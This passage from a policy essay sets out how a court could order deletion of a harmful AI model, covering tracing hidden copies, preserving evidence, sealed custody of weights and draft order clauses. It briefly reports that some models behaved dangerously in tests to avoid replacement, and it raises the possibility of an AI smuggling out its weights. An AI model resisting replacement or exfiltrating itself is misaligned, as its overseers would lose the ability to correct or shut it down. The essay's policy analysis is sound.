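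A hidden copy is also less useful if its holder can't run it unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors can account for AI computing power less intrusively than for other resources. The trillion weights alone would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or seven chips after compression to 4 bits. Inspectors could easily miss seven chips in a private office, but a secret commercial service would need far more chips and would be hard to keep out of business records.

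If someone offers a suspicious model, an investigator can compare its outputs with those of the deleted one, much as in the tests for descent. This requires recording the old model's answers before it is erased. The court could keep a few thousand secret questions and answers, along with hashes of the original files. A matching hash identifies an exact copy almost at once, but changing a single weight changes the hash. The answers should still be recognizable after small changes to the model. A match wouldn't show who was responsible, since the copy might have come from a thief or a former customer.

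### Keeping evidence for victims and investigators

Erasing the model can also destroy evidence its victims need. Suppose a patient sues the maker of a hospital's triage tool a year after the tool delayed a referral. The logs may show that the tool put the referral letter at the back of the queue. But to show that a cheap repair would have moved it to the front, an expert would probably have to run the same weights again with the same instructions, filters and software.

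The law doesn't guarantee that any of this will still exist. Under the EU AI Act, companies must keep certain documents for ten years but logs for at least six months. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) stresses this difference. The toolmaker might lawfully have discarded its logs before the patient found a lawyer. None of the forty AI laws and policies in Perez's survey fully specifies what must be preserved when a system stops.

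Preservation can also go too far, as a dispute over ChatGPT's logs in the New York Times case showed. According to *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep all the logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. On May 13 she ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs. OpenAI objected in a court filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025), that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

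The two sides later agreed to narrower terms. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) explains that OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve data ended on September 26, except for a short list of accounts. OpenAI kept the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from most of Europe. A court dealing with a harmful model could avoid several months of argument by starting with similar terms.

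### Developers' promises to keep old weights

A deletion order may also conflict with a developer's promise. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of future models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A voluntary promise doesn't excuse a company from obeying a court, but the reasons for the promise are still worth considering.

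Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Researchers can learn from old models, and some users value particular ones. Some models have behaved dangerously in tests to avoid being replaced, and models that expect their weights to survive might be less inclined to do so. The most speculative reason is that the models might have interests of their own.

The research argument for keeping a copy is the most relevant to a court, because researchers have particular reason to study a model that has hurt people. The argument about users doesn't support keeping a sealed copy, since they couldn't reach it. On the models' own interests, Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* considers the promise to preserve weights a good precedent but doubts that preservation does much directly. A judge probably wouldn't give those interests much consideration on present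 evidence.

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, finds the overall case for preserving weights considerable but rejects the argument about dangerous behaviour. Haggstrom argues that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should not have deployed it. The more serious objection to preservation is that a released model could turn out to be very good at, say, designing biological weapons. Keeping its weights might be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. One reader suggested, as a compromise, storing the weights offline in a maximum-security facility where researchers could study them, and deleting them on a fixed date.

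### Sealed custody

A court would get something close to that compromise by ordering the developer to surrender the weights to a custodian and erase its own copies, though much depends on who the custodian is.

| Who holds the weights | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, under seal | It already knows how to store and run the model | It has the most to gain from using the model again |
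| A government agency | It may have very strong security | It may want to use the model itself, especially one that is good at hacking |
| The victims | They control their own evidence | They are unlikely to be able to keep thieves out |
| An independent laboratory or escrow company | It has no stake in the case | It may never have guarded anything so valuable |

An independent custodian seems the best default, and the court doesn't have to trust it completely. The custodian can store the weights in encrypted form, with the key split among the custodian, the court and the developer so that any two shares can decrypt them. No party can then open the file alone, and the weights can still be recovered if one share is lost.

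Running the model without letting any single party see the weights is much harder. Reuel and colleagues describe methods for calculating with encrypted or divided weights, but even the best are about a hundred times slower than ordinary computing, so a ten-hour test would take about six weeks. It would be simpler for the custodian to run court-approved tests on a machine with no network connection, with experts from both sides in the room.

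Whether custody is worth the risk depends on what a thief could do with the model. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a year, or about 3% over three years. If stealing the biased hiring screener from earlier would do $3 million of damage, the expected loss is about $90,000, which is small compared with the value of evidence that thousands of applicants may need. If the model could help someone carry out an attack costing $10 billion, the expected loss is about $300 million, more than most damages claims could justify. In that case the court should have experts run the necessary tests within weeks, keep the results, and then destroy the weights.

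The custodian should return the weights if an appeal court overturns the order, or if the developer satisfies the court that it can repair the model. If neither happens, the custodian should destroy them once the last claim has ended. A fixed date for destruction is a useful backstop, because otherwise there may always be a reason to keep the weights longer.

### Clauses for an order

The following clauses would suit a hosted model whose weights the developer has not published. They assume the court has already decided on deletion. A judge would adjust the time limits according to how dangerous the model is.

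1. "The Model" means the weights in the files whose hashes appear in Schedule A, all checkpoints from the same training run, all compressed copies, and the descendants named in Schedule B.
2. Within 24 hours, the Developer must stop offering and running the Model. It must end every agent and scheduled job that uses the Model by cancelling its credentials and stopping its processes. Telling an agent to stop does not satisfy this clause.
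3. Within the same 24 hours, the Developer must suspend any process that could alter or delete the Model, its logs or its training records. It must make no new copy except the Evidence Copy.
4. Within 14 days, the Developer must file a sworn list of every copy of the Model, every place and company that holds one, and every person who has had access to the weights. The engineer who directed the search must sign the list and state what the search could not cover.
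5. Within 21 days, the Developer must give the Custodian an encrypted Evidence Copy, with the software, instructions, filters and logs needed to reproduce the Model's behaviour. Nobody may run the Evidence Copy except for tests that the Court has approved.
6. Within 30 days after the Custodian confirms that the Evidence Copy works, the Developer must purge or destroy every other copy in accordance with IEEE 2883. It may rely on destroying encryption keys only where the weights were encrypted before storage and it can account for every copy of the key.
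7. The Developer must file a certificate for each device, giving its serial number, the method used, the date, and the name of the person who checked the result. For cloud storage, the certificate must identify the account and the keys destroyed.
8. The Court will appoint an Auditor at the Developer's expense. The Auditor may inspect cloud bills, transfer logs and access records, may interview staff in private, and reports directly to the Court.
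9. Anyone may report a suspected copy to the Auditor, despite any confidentiality agreement. The Developer must not retaliate.
10. For three years, the Auditor must test suspicious models against the reference answers held by the Court. The Developer must report any copy it discovers within 48 hours. The Court will treat prompt reporting as a reason for leniency.
11. The Custodian must destroy the Evidence Copy two years after the date of this order, unless the Court orders its return or, after hearing both sides and any victim with a pending claim, sets a later date.
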